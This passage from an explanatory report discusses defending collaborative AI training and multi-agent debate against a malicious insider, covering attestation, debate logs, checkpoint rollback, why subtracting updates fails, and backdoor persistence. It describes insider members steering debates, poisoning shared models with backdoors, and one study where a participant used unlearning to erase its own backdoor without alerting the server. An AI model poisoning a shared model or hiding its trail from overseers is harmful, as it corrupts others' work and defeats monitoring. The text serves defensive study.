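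The checker also needs the data used to compute the update, which a hospital may not be allowed to share. Remote attestation avoids this problem by having a protected part of the member's computer certify which program it ran. Decentralized GRPO is easier to check because nodes with the same model could regenerate each other's answers, as Blagoev and colleagues propose.

Neither recomputation nor attestation stops an insider that trains honestly on false data, the attack that Farhadkhani and colleagues analyzed.

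### Tracing and undoing an insider's influence

If prevention fails, the group needs to find out what the insider did and undo it. The records of a debate should include every member's first answer, every message with its sender, and every later change of answer. An investigator can then rerun the debate with an honest member in the suspect's place. Because models also change their answers without influence from others, the investigator should compare many runs of both versions. The group can also discard the discussion and count the saved first answers as votes, though this doesn't help if someone has already acted on the decision.

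In shared training, the group should save regular copies of the model and record who contributed to each round. If an insider first took part in round 312 of 1,000 and the group saved a copy after round 300, the group can go back to that copy and repeat the last 700 rounds without the insider. This removes all of the insider's influence on the model, but it also throws away the honest members' work from those rounds. The method fails if the group suspects the wrong member or the insider has a second account.

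Subtracting the insider's update from the finished model takes much less computation, but it doesn't work, because honest members compute their later updates from the damaged model. Suppose the insider moves a weight from 0 to 1, and honest members then pull it back to 0.8. Subtracting the insider's change of 1 leaves the weight at −0.2 instead of 0.

Experiments by Lian and colleagues showed that continued honest training removes some backdoors and leaves others. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without repeating the training. *Get Rid Of Your Trail* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2023) showed that a single participant could use unlearning to remove its own backdoor from a shared model without alerting the server, which is a good reason to keep records outside the model. Because that participant knew exactly what it had planted, and a defender usually doesn't,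 the result doesn't show how completely a defender could remove someone else's backdoor.

### Real cases

There seems to be no published account of one member steering a deployed learning group toward an outcome that member chose. The evidence that this can happen comes from proofs and experiments. The closest real case is probably the tumor project's Site 48, whose wrong labels went unnoticed during training even though nobody had tried to hide them.

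The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that such groups are safe. Operators may have no reason to look for a backdoor that doesn't lower accuracy, and secure aggregation leaves them no record of what each member sent.
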